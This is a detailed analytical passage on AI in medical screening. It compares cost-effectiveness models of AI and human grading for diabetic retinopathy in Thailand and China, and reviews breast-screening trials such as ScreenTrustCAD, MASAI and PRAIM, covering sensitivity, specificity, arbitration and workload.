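Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders*, modelled Thailand's national programme over patients' lifetimes. Compared with human graders, AI saved about $2.70 a person and added 0.0043 QALYs, or about a day and a half of full health. At the Thai willingness-to-pay threshold of about $5,000 per QALY, the total benefit was worth about $24, nearly nine-tenths of it from better health. The result therefore depends mainly on the graders' low sensitivity. Several researchers had financial ties to Google, which developed the AI.

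If these figures are right, a triage filter would be a poor choice in Thailand. Having these graders recheck the patients the AI flags would reduce sensitivity from 95 per cent to at most the graders' own 73.7 per cent, and could spare at most 2 per cent of healthy patients a false referral.

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about AI in Shanghai, where two experienced ophthalmologists grade each set of photographs. The researchers assumed that these doctors never make mistakes. Replacing them with AI saved $83 per patient over the rest of their life but lost about 0.005 QALYs, a saving of $15,217 for each QALY lost. Lin and colleagues required a saving of at least $22,600 per QALY lost, the local economic output per person, so they judged the AI not cost-effective.

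Each screening cost $9.60 with AI and $10.10 with ophthalmologists, so cheaper grading would account for at most $15 of the $83 saving, even over 30 years of annual screening. The rest must have come mainly from examinations and treatment that patients didn't receive after the AI missed their disease. A cost-minimisation analysis would have counted all of it as a benefit.

AI grading saved so little in Shanghai because wages there are low. Lin and colleagues say that grading labour costs over 20 times as much in Singapore. The Shanghai programme also has to pay people to register patients, test their sight and take photographs, whether AI or humans grade the images. AI software made up only 7 per cent of the AI programme's on-site cost, so making it free would hardly change the result.

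AI can still save money where labour is cheap. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a cost per screening of $1.45 for the software and $3.21 for the ophthalmologist. Over 35 years, AI cost the health system $35 less per person and yielded about 0.04 more QALYs. The gain in health is surprising, because the AI was less sensitive than the ophthalmologists. It might be due to the harm from false alarms included in the economic model, since false alarms were less common with AI.

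Huang and colleagues also gave missed disease a small penalty. They valued a year of blindness at 0.81 of a year in full health and a year of diabetes without retinopathy at 0.94, whereas the Shanghai model used 0.55 and 0.87. Preventing a year of blindness was therefore worth about two and a half times as much in the Shanghai model, which makes a less sensitive AI less likely to appear worthwhile there.

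The best setting for the AI also depends on these values. Leigh and colleagues describe a Chinese analysis by Wang and colleagues that tested 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity. The most cost-effective AI had a sensitivity of 96.9 per cent and a specificity of 80.3 per cent, so it missed few cases but raised many false alarms. In rural areas, where patients travel further for an unnecessary appointment, the most cost-effective AI was more specific (85.6 per cent) and less sensitive (94.7 per cent). Singapore's model, by contrast, included the cost of false alarms but assigned no cost to missed cases.

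### Whether patients see the specialist

Finding disease helps only if the patient then goes to a specialist. The share of people with referable disease who do so is the sensitivity of the grading multiplied by the share of referred patients who attend. In the Shanghai model, 50.4 per cent of referred patients attended, whether a human or the AI had graded their photographs. With perfect human grading, 50.4 per cent of people with referable disease therefore reached a specialist, compared with 40.6 per cent with the AI, which had a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent.

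Higher attendance among the patients the AI referred could make up for the cases it missed. Attendance would have to reach 62.6 per cent, a relative increase of about 24 per cent, for the AI to match the ophthalmologists. This fits what Lin and colleagues found when they varied attendance. The AI became cost-effective with an increase of 7.5 per cent, and with 25 per cent it cost less and produced better health outcomes than human grading.

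Such an increase is possible because AI can give the result while the patient is still in the clinic, so staff can explain the referral immediately. In Shanghai, results from human graders took two weeks. Lin and colleagues cite a Missouri study in which the share of referred patients who completed an eye examination within a year rose from 18.7 to 55.4 per cent after a programme adopted AI. Shanghai would need a much smaller rise, but its attendance was already much higher than Missouri's was before AI. In a separate survey, Lin and colleagues found that Shanghai residents liked fast results but preferred human graders to AI.

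Of the 18 economic analyses that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, only two, both American, allowed attendance to differ between AI and human grading. In Thailand, Srisubat and colleagues estimated that better attendance could bring benefits of about $20 to $50 a person, compared with $24 in their main analysis.

AI can also increase the number of people who get screened. ADA Meeting News describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered an AI eye examination completed it, compared with 22 per cent of those who received usual care. Convenience may explain much of that difference. A camera in the same clinic with a fast human grader might achieve a similar completion rate, but the trial did not test that.

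When AI is the first filter, people it clears can get their results at once, but those it flags, who most need to keep an appointment, have to wait for a grader. Singapore may have found a way around this problem. According to Lianhe Zaobao, most reports there are now ready within an hour, even with human review, and staff can tell patients about signs of retinopathy that day instead of weeks later.

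## China's diabetic eye screening: 270 scenarios for dividing the work

Singapore's model assumed that every way of dividing the grading finds the same amount of disease, so it could compare only costs. Yueye Wang, Xiaotong Han, Mingguang He, Lei Zhang and their colleagues, at universities in China, Hong Kong and Australia, modelled health as well, simulating 100,000 people in China over their lifetimes under 270 screening scenarios. The best strategy was arbitration between the AI and a human grader, which they call "copilot" screening.

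The scenarios include human grading, AI alone and combinations of the two, so they allow a three-way comparison. But this is a simulation, and the team's abstracts report the copilot's advantage only over human grading, not over AI alone. The estimate also changed greatly between 2025 and 2026, from a costly health gain to a cost saving with almost no health gain.

### From a photograph to a lifetime

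The model combines a decision tree with a Markov model. The decision tree covers one round of screening and splits people by whether they have the disease, whether the graders flag them, whether they see a specialist and whether they accept treatment. The Markov model covers the following years, in which people move between health states with set probabilities.

*Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fully describes an earlier model of this kind, which shows how the calculation works. That model covers AI screening without human graders, and the 270-scenario model may use different figures.

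Of every 1,000 people with diabetes in the 2024 model, about 74 have referable retinopathy at the start. An AI with a sensitivity of 93.3 per cent flags 69 of them. Half of those see a specialist, and 70 per cent of that half accept treatment, so 24 people get treated:

0.0744 × 0.933 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.024

The AI misses only 5 people in this round. Another 45 go untreated because they don't attend or they refuse treatment.

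The Markov part then has five states: no referable retinopathy, untreated referable retinopathy, treated referable retinopathy, blindness and death. Each year, 7 per cent of people in the first state develop referable retinopathy. Published studies report progression over different periods, so the team converted their rates to probabilities with the formula

p = 1 − e^(−rt)

where r is the yearly rate and t the number of years. A rate of 0.10 a year gives a probability of 9.5 per cent after one year and 39 per cent after five, rather than 50, because someone who has already progressed can't do so again.

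A person the AI misses stays in the untreated state but can still be detected at the next screening. The harm from a miss therefore depends partly on how soon that screening comes, so there is good reason to vary the interval along with the division of work.

Each year a patient spends in a health state adds a cost and a fraction of a QALY. The 2024 model also discounts the future, counting health 3.5 per cent less for each year of delay. A year of full health 30 years from now counts as little more than a third of a year today. Since blindness from diabetes usually comes late, discounting reduces the estimated benefit of preventing it.

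### Who reads what

The model compares 270 scenarios, which combine nine strategies, five age groups and six screening intervals. Annual copilot screening at ages 20 to 79 ranked best in both 2025 and 2026. The team has presented the model in a preprint and three conference abstracts, all with similar titles. Together, the abstracts identify four of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | Who reads the photographs |
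|---|---|
| Manual screening | Human graders read them all |
| AI only | The AI reads them all |
| Copilot, earlier called "AI·M+M2" | The AI and a human each read them all, and a second human reads those on which they disagree |
| "AI+M2[Se]" | The AI reads them all, and humans check some that it grades as negative but high-risk |

The other five presumably divide the work among the same readers in other ways. One may well be a triage filter like Singapore's, but the abstracts don't mention one, so it's unclear from them whether the copilot would do better.

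They also don't specify how many people read each photograph in manual screening. In Lifeline Express, the national programme behind the team's 2024 study, one grader reads every photograph. Another grader then checks all the positives and a random 15 per cent of the negatives, and a more senior "secondary" grader settles disagreements. This averages roughly 1.2 readings per photograph. If manual screening in the 270-scenario model works like this, the copilot replaces a human check of some photographs with an AI check of all of them.

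AI+M2[Se] is a triage filter in reverse, because humans check people the AI has cleared rather than people it has flagged. If h is the share of the AI's missed cases that it marks as high-risk, and the AI's positives go straight to a specialist, then

sensitivity = s1 + (1 − s1)·h·s3

where s1 is the AI's sensitivity and s3 that of the human checking its negatives. With s1 = 0.93, h = 0.5 and s3 = 0.95, the sensitivity is 0.963. The human can only add referrals, so specificity can never exceed the AI's.

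In *What is the Role of Humans in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract from May 2025, Zhang calls this strategy a cost-saving alternative and reports that it might become the most cost-effective if the human experts reached a sensitivity of 97.9 per cent. That sensitivity would be hard to reach. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), regional graders in a nationwide programme detected 74.0 per cent of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. Experts would probably do better, but they would be looking for disease in photographs that the AI had already cleared.

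### Agreement or arbitration?

Wang, Hu and colleagues describe the winning strategy differently in their March 2025 preprint, *What is the role of human decisions*. Their abstract states that the programme makes referral decisions "when both humans and AI agree". Read literally, this means that people are referred to a specialist only if both the AI and the human flag them. The two conference abstracts that spell out the rule describe arbitration instead.

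The team almost certainly modelled arbitration, because the preprint puts the copilot's benefit at $4.64 million per 100,000 people, exactly the figure that Zhang gives two months later for a strategy in which a secondary grader reviews disagreements.

It would also be odd for the agreement rule to come out best. It refers the same people as a triage filter, since both require two positive readings, but the programme pays a human to read every photograph instead of only those the AI flags. Switching to the filter would save money without changing any decisions. Neither rule can prevent more blindness than the same human working alone on the same schedule, yet Zhang reports that the copilot added 426 years free of blindness. The preprint's wording is probably a loose summary of a rule in which a shared verdict stands and a disagreement goes to someone else.

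### Two versions of the result

In September 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues presented the same comparison in *What Is the Role of Humans in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, with very different results. The table shows the copilot's advantage over manual screening per 100,000 people.

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cost | $0.90m more | $1.32m less |
| Extra years free of blindness | 426 | 49.33 |
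| Extra QALYs | 146 | 14.73 |
| Extra full health per person | 12.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Net benefit at $38,052 per QALY | $4.65m | $1.88m |

The net benefit converts health into money at the willingness-to-pay threshold and subtracts the extra cost. The team used $38,052 per QALY, three times China's yearly economic output (GDP) per person. For the two versions, this gives

146 × $38,052 − $0.90m = $4.65m

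14.73 × $38,052 + $1.32m = $1.88m

Both agree with the published totals, apart from a rounding difference of about $10,000 in the first. In 2025 the copilot cost more and was worthwhile only because of the health it added, whereas in 2026 about 70 per cent of the benefit is money saved. The 14.73 QALYs gained among 100,000 people average 0.000147 years each, or 1.3 hours of full health over a lifetime. The few people who keep their sight benefit more than this, but for the population as a whole the two strategies are almost equally good for health.

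The 2026 abstracts don't explain the change. *What is the role of human decisions*, a 2026 abstract by Wang, Han and colleagues for a tele-ophthalmology meeting, gives the same saving and the same 14.73 QALYs. It describes the winning scenario as screening "in all ages" rather than at ages 20 to 79, which is probably the same thing in a population aged 18 to 79.

Both versions use the healthcare provider's costs, the same simulated population, nine strategies and the same threshold, so these don't explain why the results differ. Nor is the value placed on sight the main reason. Each year free of blindness brought 0.34 QALYs in 2025 and 0.30 in 2026, while the number of such years the copilot gained over manual screening fell almost ninefold. That fall could have happened if the team raised its estimate of the human graders' sensitivity, lowered its estimate of the AI's, or compared the copilot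 with a manual programme that screens people more often.

Finding fewer extra cases would also reduce spending on treatment, but it wouldn't by itself produce a saving. If manual screening uses one human per photograph, the copilot can't save money on grading, because it also needs one, plus the AI and an arbiter. Avoided blindness accounts for little of the saving. Wang and colleagues cite a burden of up to about $4,000 a year for each blind person in low- and middle-income countries, so 49 fewer years of blindness would save about $0.2 million. The remaining $1.1 million probably comes from fewer unnecessary specialist visits. A specialist's examination costs $57 in Shanghai, so saving that much would take about 20,000 fewer visits, or one fewer for every five people over a lifetime.

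### The price of a QALY in China

The 2025 version looks two and a half times as good as the 2026 version only because the team values a QALY so highly. According to *Cost-effectiveness of semaglutide versus dulaglutide for Type 2 Diabetes in China*, a treatment is cost-effective under China's 2020 guidelines if a QALY costs less than one year's GDP per person, and acceptable at up to three times that amount.

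Some health economists consider the upper limit too generous. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness analysis of 11 treatment paths*, a study of lung-cancer drugs, cites an estimate by Cai and colleagues of about one and a half times GDP per person. *Public health impact and cost-effectiveness of rotavirus vaccination in China* uses a much lower range, $1,151 to $4,550, from Woods and colleagues. This range reflects opportunity cost, the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the health system.

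| Value of one QALY | Net benefit, May 2025 | Net benefit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $38,052 (three times GDP per person) | $4.65m | $1.88m |
| $19,091 (about one and a half times) | $1.88m | $1.60m |
| $12,684 (GDP per person) | $0.95m | $1.51m |
| $4,550 (top of the range by Woods and colleagues) | −$0.24m | $1.39m |

At thresholds below about $17,000 per QALY, the copilot looks better in the later version than in the earlier one, even though its health gain is only a tenth as large. In the earlier version, each QALY costs $6,194, so the copilot isn't worth its cost at a threshold of $4,550. In the later version, it is worthwhile at any threshold because it saves money and adds a little health, but this depends on the saving being real.

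### When manual screening or AI alone wins

Wang and colleagues report that the copilot remained the best strategy across a wide range of inputs, with two exceptions. Manual screening is best if the second grader's specificity falls below 88.7 per cent, and AI alone becomes cost-effective if its specificity exceeds 96.9 per cent. Both limits concern false alarms, which fits the idea that the later version's savings come mostly from avoiding unnecessary visits.

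The arbitration rule helps explain the limit on the second grader. If the three readers' errors are independent, the final decision differs from the first grader's only when the AI and the second grader both disagree with the first. This corrects a false alarm with probability (1 − p2)·p1·p3, and creates one with probability p2·(1 − p1)·(1 − p3), where p1, p2 and p3 are the specificities of the AI, the first grader and the second grader. Arbitration is therefore more specific than the first grader alone when

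O1·O3 > O2

where O is the odds p/(1 − p) for each reader.

Suppose the first grader has a specificity of 98.2 per cent, like the regional graders in the 2018 study, and the AI has 87.7 per cent, like the most accurate setting in the team's 2024 study. The odds are then 54.6 and 7.1, so O3 has to exceed 7.65. That means a specificity above 88.4 per cent, close to the published 88.7. The match may be luck, because the 270-scenario model also includes costs and missed disease and may use other inputs. But the mechanism is plausible, because the AI raises many false alarms that the second grader has to dismiss.

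Trained graders usually exceed a specificity of 88.7 per cent. *Assessment of Training Outcomes of Nurse Readers for Diabetic Retinopathy Telescreening* reports specificities of 91.7 and 97.0 per cent for sight-threatening disease. However, those figures cover all the photographs a grader reads, whereas an arbiter reads only the disputed ones, which are likely to be harder.

With the accuracies above, the AI and the first grader would disagree on about 137 of every 1,000 healthy people. A second grader with a specificity of 97 per cent would make 30 false alarms if she read all 1,000. If 20 of those fell among the 137 disputed cases, her specificity as an arbiter would be 85 per cent, and manual screening would be the better choice. A programme should therefore test its arbiters on disputed photographs. The breast-screening evidence also suggests this, because arbiters there passed over most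 of the extra cancers that the AI found.

By the same reasoning, the AI is more specific than the arbitrated decision only if O1 exceeds O2·O3. With two graders at 98.2 per cent, that requires a specificity above 99.9 per cent. At 96.9 per cent, the AI still raises more false alarms than the copilot, but AI alone wins because there are too few to justify the cost of employing people to prevent them. In the rural Chinese model by Huang and colleagues, an ophthalmologist's grading cost $3.21 a patient, so a $57 specialist visit costs about as much as 18 readings. A human who reads everything would therefore have to prevent one false referral for every 18 healthy people to cover the cost of her readings, but an AI with a specificity of 96.9 per cent wrongly refers only one in 32. The human may still find disease that the AI misses, which could explain why the team's limit isn't lower.

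The analyses from Thailand, Shanghai and rural China all assumed specificities of at least 98 per cent, so their AI would be accurate enough to work alone in this model, which requires more than 96.9 per cent. Evaluations in practice mostly give lower figures.

| Evidence | AI specificity |
|---|---|
| 34 real-world studies, pooled by Joseph and colleagues | 89% |
| A Chinese national system tested on about 47,000 patients | 92.5% |
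| The 2018 comparison with regional graders | 95.7% |

The pooled figure comes from *From validation to public health impact*, a 2026 review, and the Chinese figure from *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review. Newer systems may do better than either figure.

The pooled figure also leaves out photographs too poor to grade. An AI working alone usually refers patients with such photographs. If it correctly clears 97.5 per cent of healthy people with usable photographs but refers the 5 per cent whose photographs are unusable, its specificity across all healthy people is 92.6 per cent. A fair comparison would also count the patients whom human graders refer because of unusable photographs.

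The limit would probably be higher if the 270-scenario model included patients' own costs. It counts only the provider's costs, so it understates what an unnecessary visit costs society. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues estimate that a specialist visit takes about a quarter of a day, and they count the lost income of a family member who comes along. In the rural model, counting costs to society raised AI's saving over ophthalmologists from $35 to $92 a person.

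Wang and colleagues' analysis supports human graders when the AI raises more than about 3 false alarms per 100 healthy people, and AI alone when it raises fewer. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that human involvement "remains essential" even where AI is highly mature.

### Do the human and the AI miss the same eyes?

The abstracts describe the AI and the human as grading independently, meaning that neither sees the other's answer. Their errors could still be correlated. None of the abstracts mentions this, so it is unclear whether the team allowed for it.

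Human graders and AI sometimes make the same errors in eye screening. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* compared non-physician graders, ophthalmologists and an AI on 300 retinal photographs. All three misjudged several photographs. The paper lists six with disease that the readers consistently missed and two without it that they consistently flagged. Among the human readers, the most common reason for missing referable retinopathy was diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

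In the 2024 model, raising the AI's sensitivity from 93.3 to 96.3 per cent added 839 QALYs among 251,535 people, or about 110 QALYs per 100,000 people for each percentage point. If each point adds about as many QALYs in the 270-scenario model, the copilot's 14.73 QALYs correspond to a sensitivity gain of about 0.13 points, or roughly one more detection per 750 people with the disease.

Shared misses could easily outweigh the copilot's gain of 14.73 QALYs. In the worked example of arbitration at the start, making 5 in 100 diseased eyes invisible to all three readers lowered sensitivity from 98.5 to 94.9 per cent. A drop of 3.6 points would mean losing about 400 QALYs per 100,000 people. If the copilot's gain depends on independent errors, shared misses could turn it into a net loss.

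That comparison is somewhat unfair to the copilot if manual screening also relies on several human graders. Two people with the same training may make the same mistakes more often than a person and an AI do, and such shared errors would then hurt manual screening more. To model this, researchers would need grades from the AI and each human for the same photographs, so they could count how often all the graders are wrong at once.

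### The most accurate AI and the best value

The team's 2024 study looked more narrowly at how an AI working alone should balance missed cases against false alarms. It used 865,152 photographs of 251,535 people with diabetes from the Lifeline Express programme. It treated the human graders' decisions as the correct answers, so it couldn't compare the AI with humans, and it didn't test the two working together.

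The AI gives each photograph a probability for each of five grades and normally picks the most likely. The researchers added a threshold for each grade, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, so that the AI could choose a grade only if its probability exceeded that grade's threshold. For example, if the AI gives a referable grade a probability of 0.5 and a non-referable grade 0.4, it normally refers the patient. With a threshold of 0.6 on the referable grade, it would clear them. Ten thresholds for each of the three referable grades gave 1,000 combinations, and ten for each of the two non-referable grades gave another 100.

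The most accurate setting had a sensitivity of 93.3 per cent and a specificity of 87.7 per cent. Specificity was lower than in the AI's earlier tests because the researchers counted unusable photographs as positive. The table compares the most accurate setting with three others over 30 years. The last column is a recalculation at GDP per person.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Net benefit at $30,828 per QALY | Net benefit at $10,276 per QALY |
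|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% / 90.3% | −$5.5m | −1,490 | −$40.4m | −$9.8m |
| 94.4% / 86.3% | $2.9m | 315 | $6.8m | $0.4m |
| 96.3% / 80.4% | $14.8m | 839 | $11.0m | −$6.2m |

At a threshold of three times GDP per person, the most cost-effective setting had a sensitivity of 96.3 per cent. A later review gives its sensitivity as 96.9 per cent and its specificity as 80.3 per cent. The setting's extra false alarms are worth accepting because a missed case can end in blindness, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary visit. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that in poor rural areas one more case of blindness costs as much as about 14 extra referrals.

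The advantage depends heavily on the threshold. At one times GDP per person, the same setting is worse value than the most accurate one, and the best setting has 94.4 per cent sensitivity and 86.3 per cent specificity. Its net benefit of $0.4 million is less than $2 a person over 30 years. The most accurate AI therefore isn't necessarily the best value, but at the lower threshold it comes very close.

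Wang and colleagues also recommend a minimum sensitivity of 88.2 per cent, because the setting in the table's first row saves money. That is a poor reason to accept the setting, which saves only $3,719 for each QALY lost, when the team is willing to pay $30,828 to gain one. Its net benefit is strongly negative at either threshold, so a programme that used the team's own valuation would reject it.

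The best setting also varied by place. In cities it had a sensitivity of 96.9 per cent and a specificity of 77.5 per cent. In the countryside it was less sensitive and more specific, partly because patients travel further. Referable retinopathy was also less common there (5.4 per cent, against 8.1 per cent in cities), and only a third of patients attended after a referral, compared with half in cities, so finding one more case does less good.

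These settings are for an AI working alone and may not suit one working with people. The more sensitive setting has a sensitivity of 96.3 per cent and a specificity of 80.4 per cent. If two graders have sensitivities of 90 and 95 per cent and specificities of 98.2 per cent, and all errors are independent, moving the AI to this setting from its most accurate one adds 3 points to its own sensitivity but only 0.4 to the copilot's, because the graders already catch most of what the AI misses. The change also raises the number of healthy people whose photographs go to the second grader from about 137 to 207 per 1,000. The best AI for a copilot would probably raise fewer false alarms than the best AI working alone. A fair comparison of the nine strategies would therefore choose the AI's setting separately for each.

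## Breast screening: radiologists and AI tested on real patients

The economic models of eye screening had to assume how accurate each combination of readers was, but breast-screening programmes have tested AI on women at real appointments, so researchers can count the cancers each combination found. In large studies from Sweden, Germany and Spain, radiologists with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists without it, and in most of the studies they had far less to read. Only one, Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, also reported results for AI alone, and radiologists still decided whom to recall. None of the studies has reported whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

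### Double reading

In double reading, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). European guidelines recommend it to ensure high sensitivity, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. Sweden has similar discussions, but *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the second reader at Karolinska University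 Hospital can see the first reader's decision, so the two readings aren't always independent.

Consensus review differs from arbitration because the radiologists also discuss cases that both readers flagged. One reader's flag is enough for a case to be discussed, which keeps sensitivity high but means that many healthy women are flagged. The discussion then removes most of these false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study by Healy and colleagues in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

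Double reading takes a lot of work. The German study found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so radiologists did more than 300 readings for each cancer. Several countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers have mostly asked whether AI could take over some of the readings. They usually compare the results with those of two radiologists, a tougher standard than the single clinician used in most studies of AI.

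### ScreenTrustCAD: the same women, different readers

ScreenTrustCAD ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists didn't see the AI's result while reading. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. The researchers later worked out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to that discussion.

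The programme acted on the AI's flags, which a study of old mammograms can't do. If the AI flags an old mammogram that radiologists had judged normal, the woman wasn't recalled at the time, so nobody knows whether a recall would have found a cancer. This may be one reason why *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), which pooled 13 mostly retrospective studies, found no average change in cancer detection.

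The table combines cancer counts from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* with rates that Sossavi and colleagues list for the trial.

| Readers before the consensus discussion | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 2.80% |
| AI alone | about 246 | 1.55% |
| Two radiologists and AI | about 269 | 3.10% |

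One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists and recalled about 70 fewer women. The 4 per cent gain in detection has a confidence interval of 0 to 9 per cent, so the true gain could be close to zero. Still, the trial is good evidence that this AI could do the second reader's job. It also implies that a radiologist finds more cancers with AI than alone, although it had no arm with a single radiologist. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers, and neither could have found more than that alone, because any cancer one of them flagged also counts for the pair.

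It is less clear whether a radiologist and AI together do better than either alone. A single radiologist with AI found 15 more cancers than AI alone, but recalled nearly 700 more women, or about 46 for each extra cancer.

The label "AI alone" is also misleading, because radiologists discussed every case that the AI flagged before recalling anyone. A later analysis of 54,991 of the women shows how much difference these discussions made. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* gives most of the figures below, and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the cancer yield for cases that two radiologists flagged. The last column is the product of the two before it.

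| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

Radiologists dismissed more than 95 per cent of the cases that only the AI had flagged. They presumably recalled only the most suspicious, which partly explains why so many of the recalled women had cancer. But even counting the dismissed cases, those flagged only by the AI led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag as those flagged by only one radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. The number of cancers they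 dismissed is unknown because the women they didn't recall had no further tests.

The AI's recall rate of 1.55 per cent was measured after humans had discussed and checked its flags. Without that discussion, it would have recalled many more women. The AI found about 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, which, at the rates in the table, implies roughly 1,900 cases flagged only by the AI. Another 632 cases were flagged by the AI and one radiologist. The AI therefore flagged at least 2,500 women, or 4.6 per cent, compared with the 2.93 per cent recalled under normal double reading.

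In a simulation with 275,900 mammograms, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that replacing the second reader with AI would raise the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent. The extra arbitration would take time, but total human workload would still fall by 30 to 45 per cent because people would do far fewer ordinary readings.

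### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI, Transpara 1.7.0, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

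In the MASAI trial, a human still read every mammogram, and the AI only selected which ones were worth a second reading. It therefore wasn't a triage filter like the one in Singapore's model. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether radiologists working with AI do better than either alone.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports outcomes over the following two years.

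| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0021), but the trial can't show which part of the system caused it. A radiologist may have noticed a cancer because the AI marked it, because a score of 10 made her look harder, or because she had fewer mammograms to read that day.

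MASAI also doesn't show what AI does for a programme with only one reader, as in the United States. AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found no significant change in cancer detection or recall when American radiologists used an AI tool. The difference from the Swedish results could come from the AI, the radiologists or the way they worked together, but giving a radiologist AI doesn't automatically produce the Swedish gains.

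### Why interval cancers are the stronger test

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. MASAI also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Finding more cancers at screening could mean catching dangerous ones earlier, or finding harmless ones that would never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, help distinguish these possibilities. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* notes that they tend to have less favourable characteristics than cancers found at screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers they would otherwise miss, there should be fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers also reveal some of the cases that every reader missed or that a consensus discussion wrongly dismissed,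 which ScreenTrustCAD couldn't count from recalls alone.

MASAI found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the trial's preset criterion for being non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, which was to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent.

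ecancer reports the result as a 12 per cent reduction in cancer diagnoses in the following years. The trial doesn't establish this (p = 0.41). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of that size, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48), but chance could easily explain both differences.

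Even a perfect reader couldn't prevent every interval cancer, because some grow after the screening or don't show on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancer and saw signs of cancer in only 31 per cent. If MASAI's mammograms were similar, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group were visible at screening. The fall of 11 with AI, though modest, would then be more than a third of what better reading could achieve.

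Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, a statistically significant increase. It was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise came from extra detection. The increase needs careful interpretation because any harmless cancers found at screening would also raise sensitivity.

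The problem is clear with in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists with AI found 68 of them, compared with 45 under double reading, yet sensitivity was about 91 per cent in both groups. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so those that screening misses seldom appear as interval cancers and are mostly left out of the sensitivity calculation.

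### PRAIM: when radiologists choose their cases

Eisemann and colleagues report on Germany's PRAIM study, which is much larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use software with AI support. The software was Vara MG, and its maker, Vara, employed some of the researchers.

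The AI supported radiologists in two ways. Normal triaging tagged the 57 per cent of mammograms that looked very unlikely to show cancer. The safety net covered the 1.5 per cent that looked most suspicious. A radiologist first read such a case without help. If she judged it normal, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The designers hoped that having her commit to an opinion first would limit automation bias.

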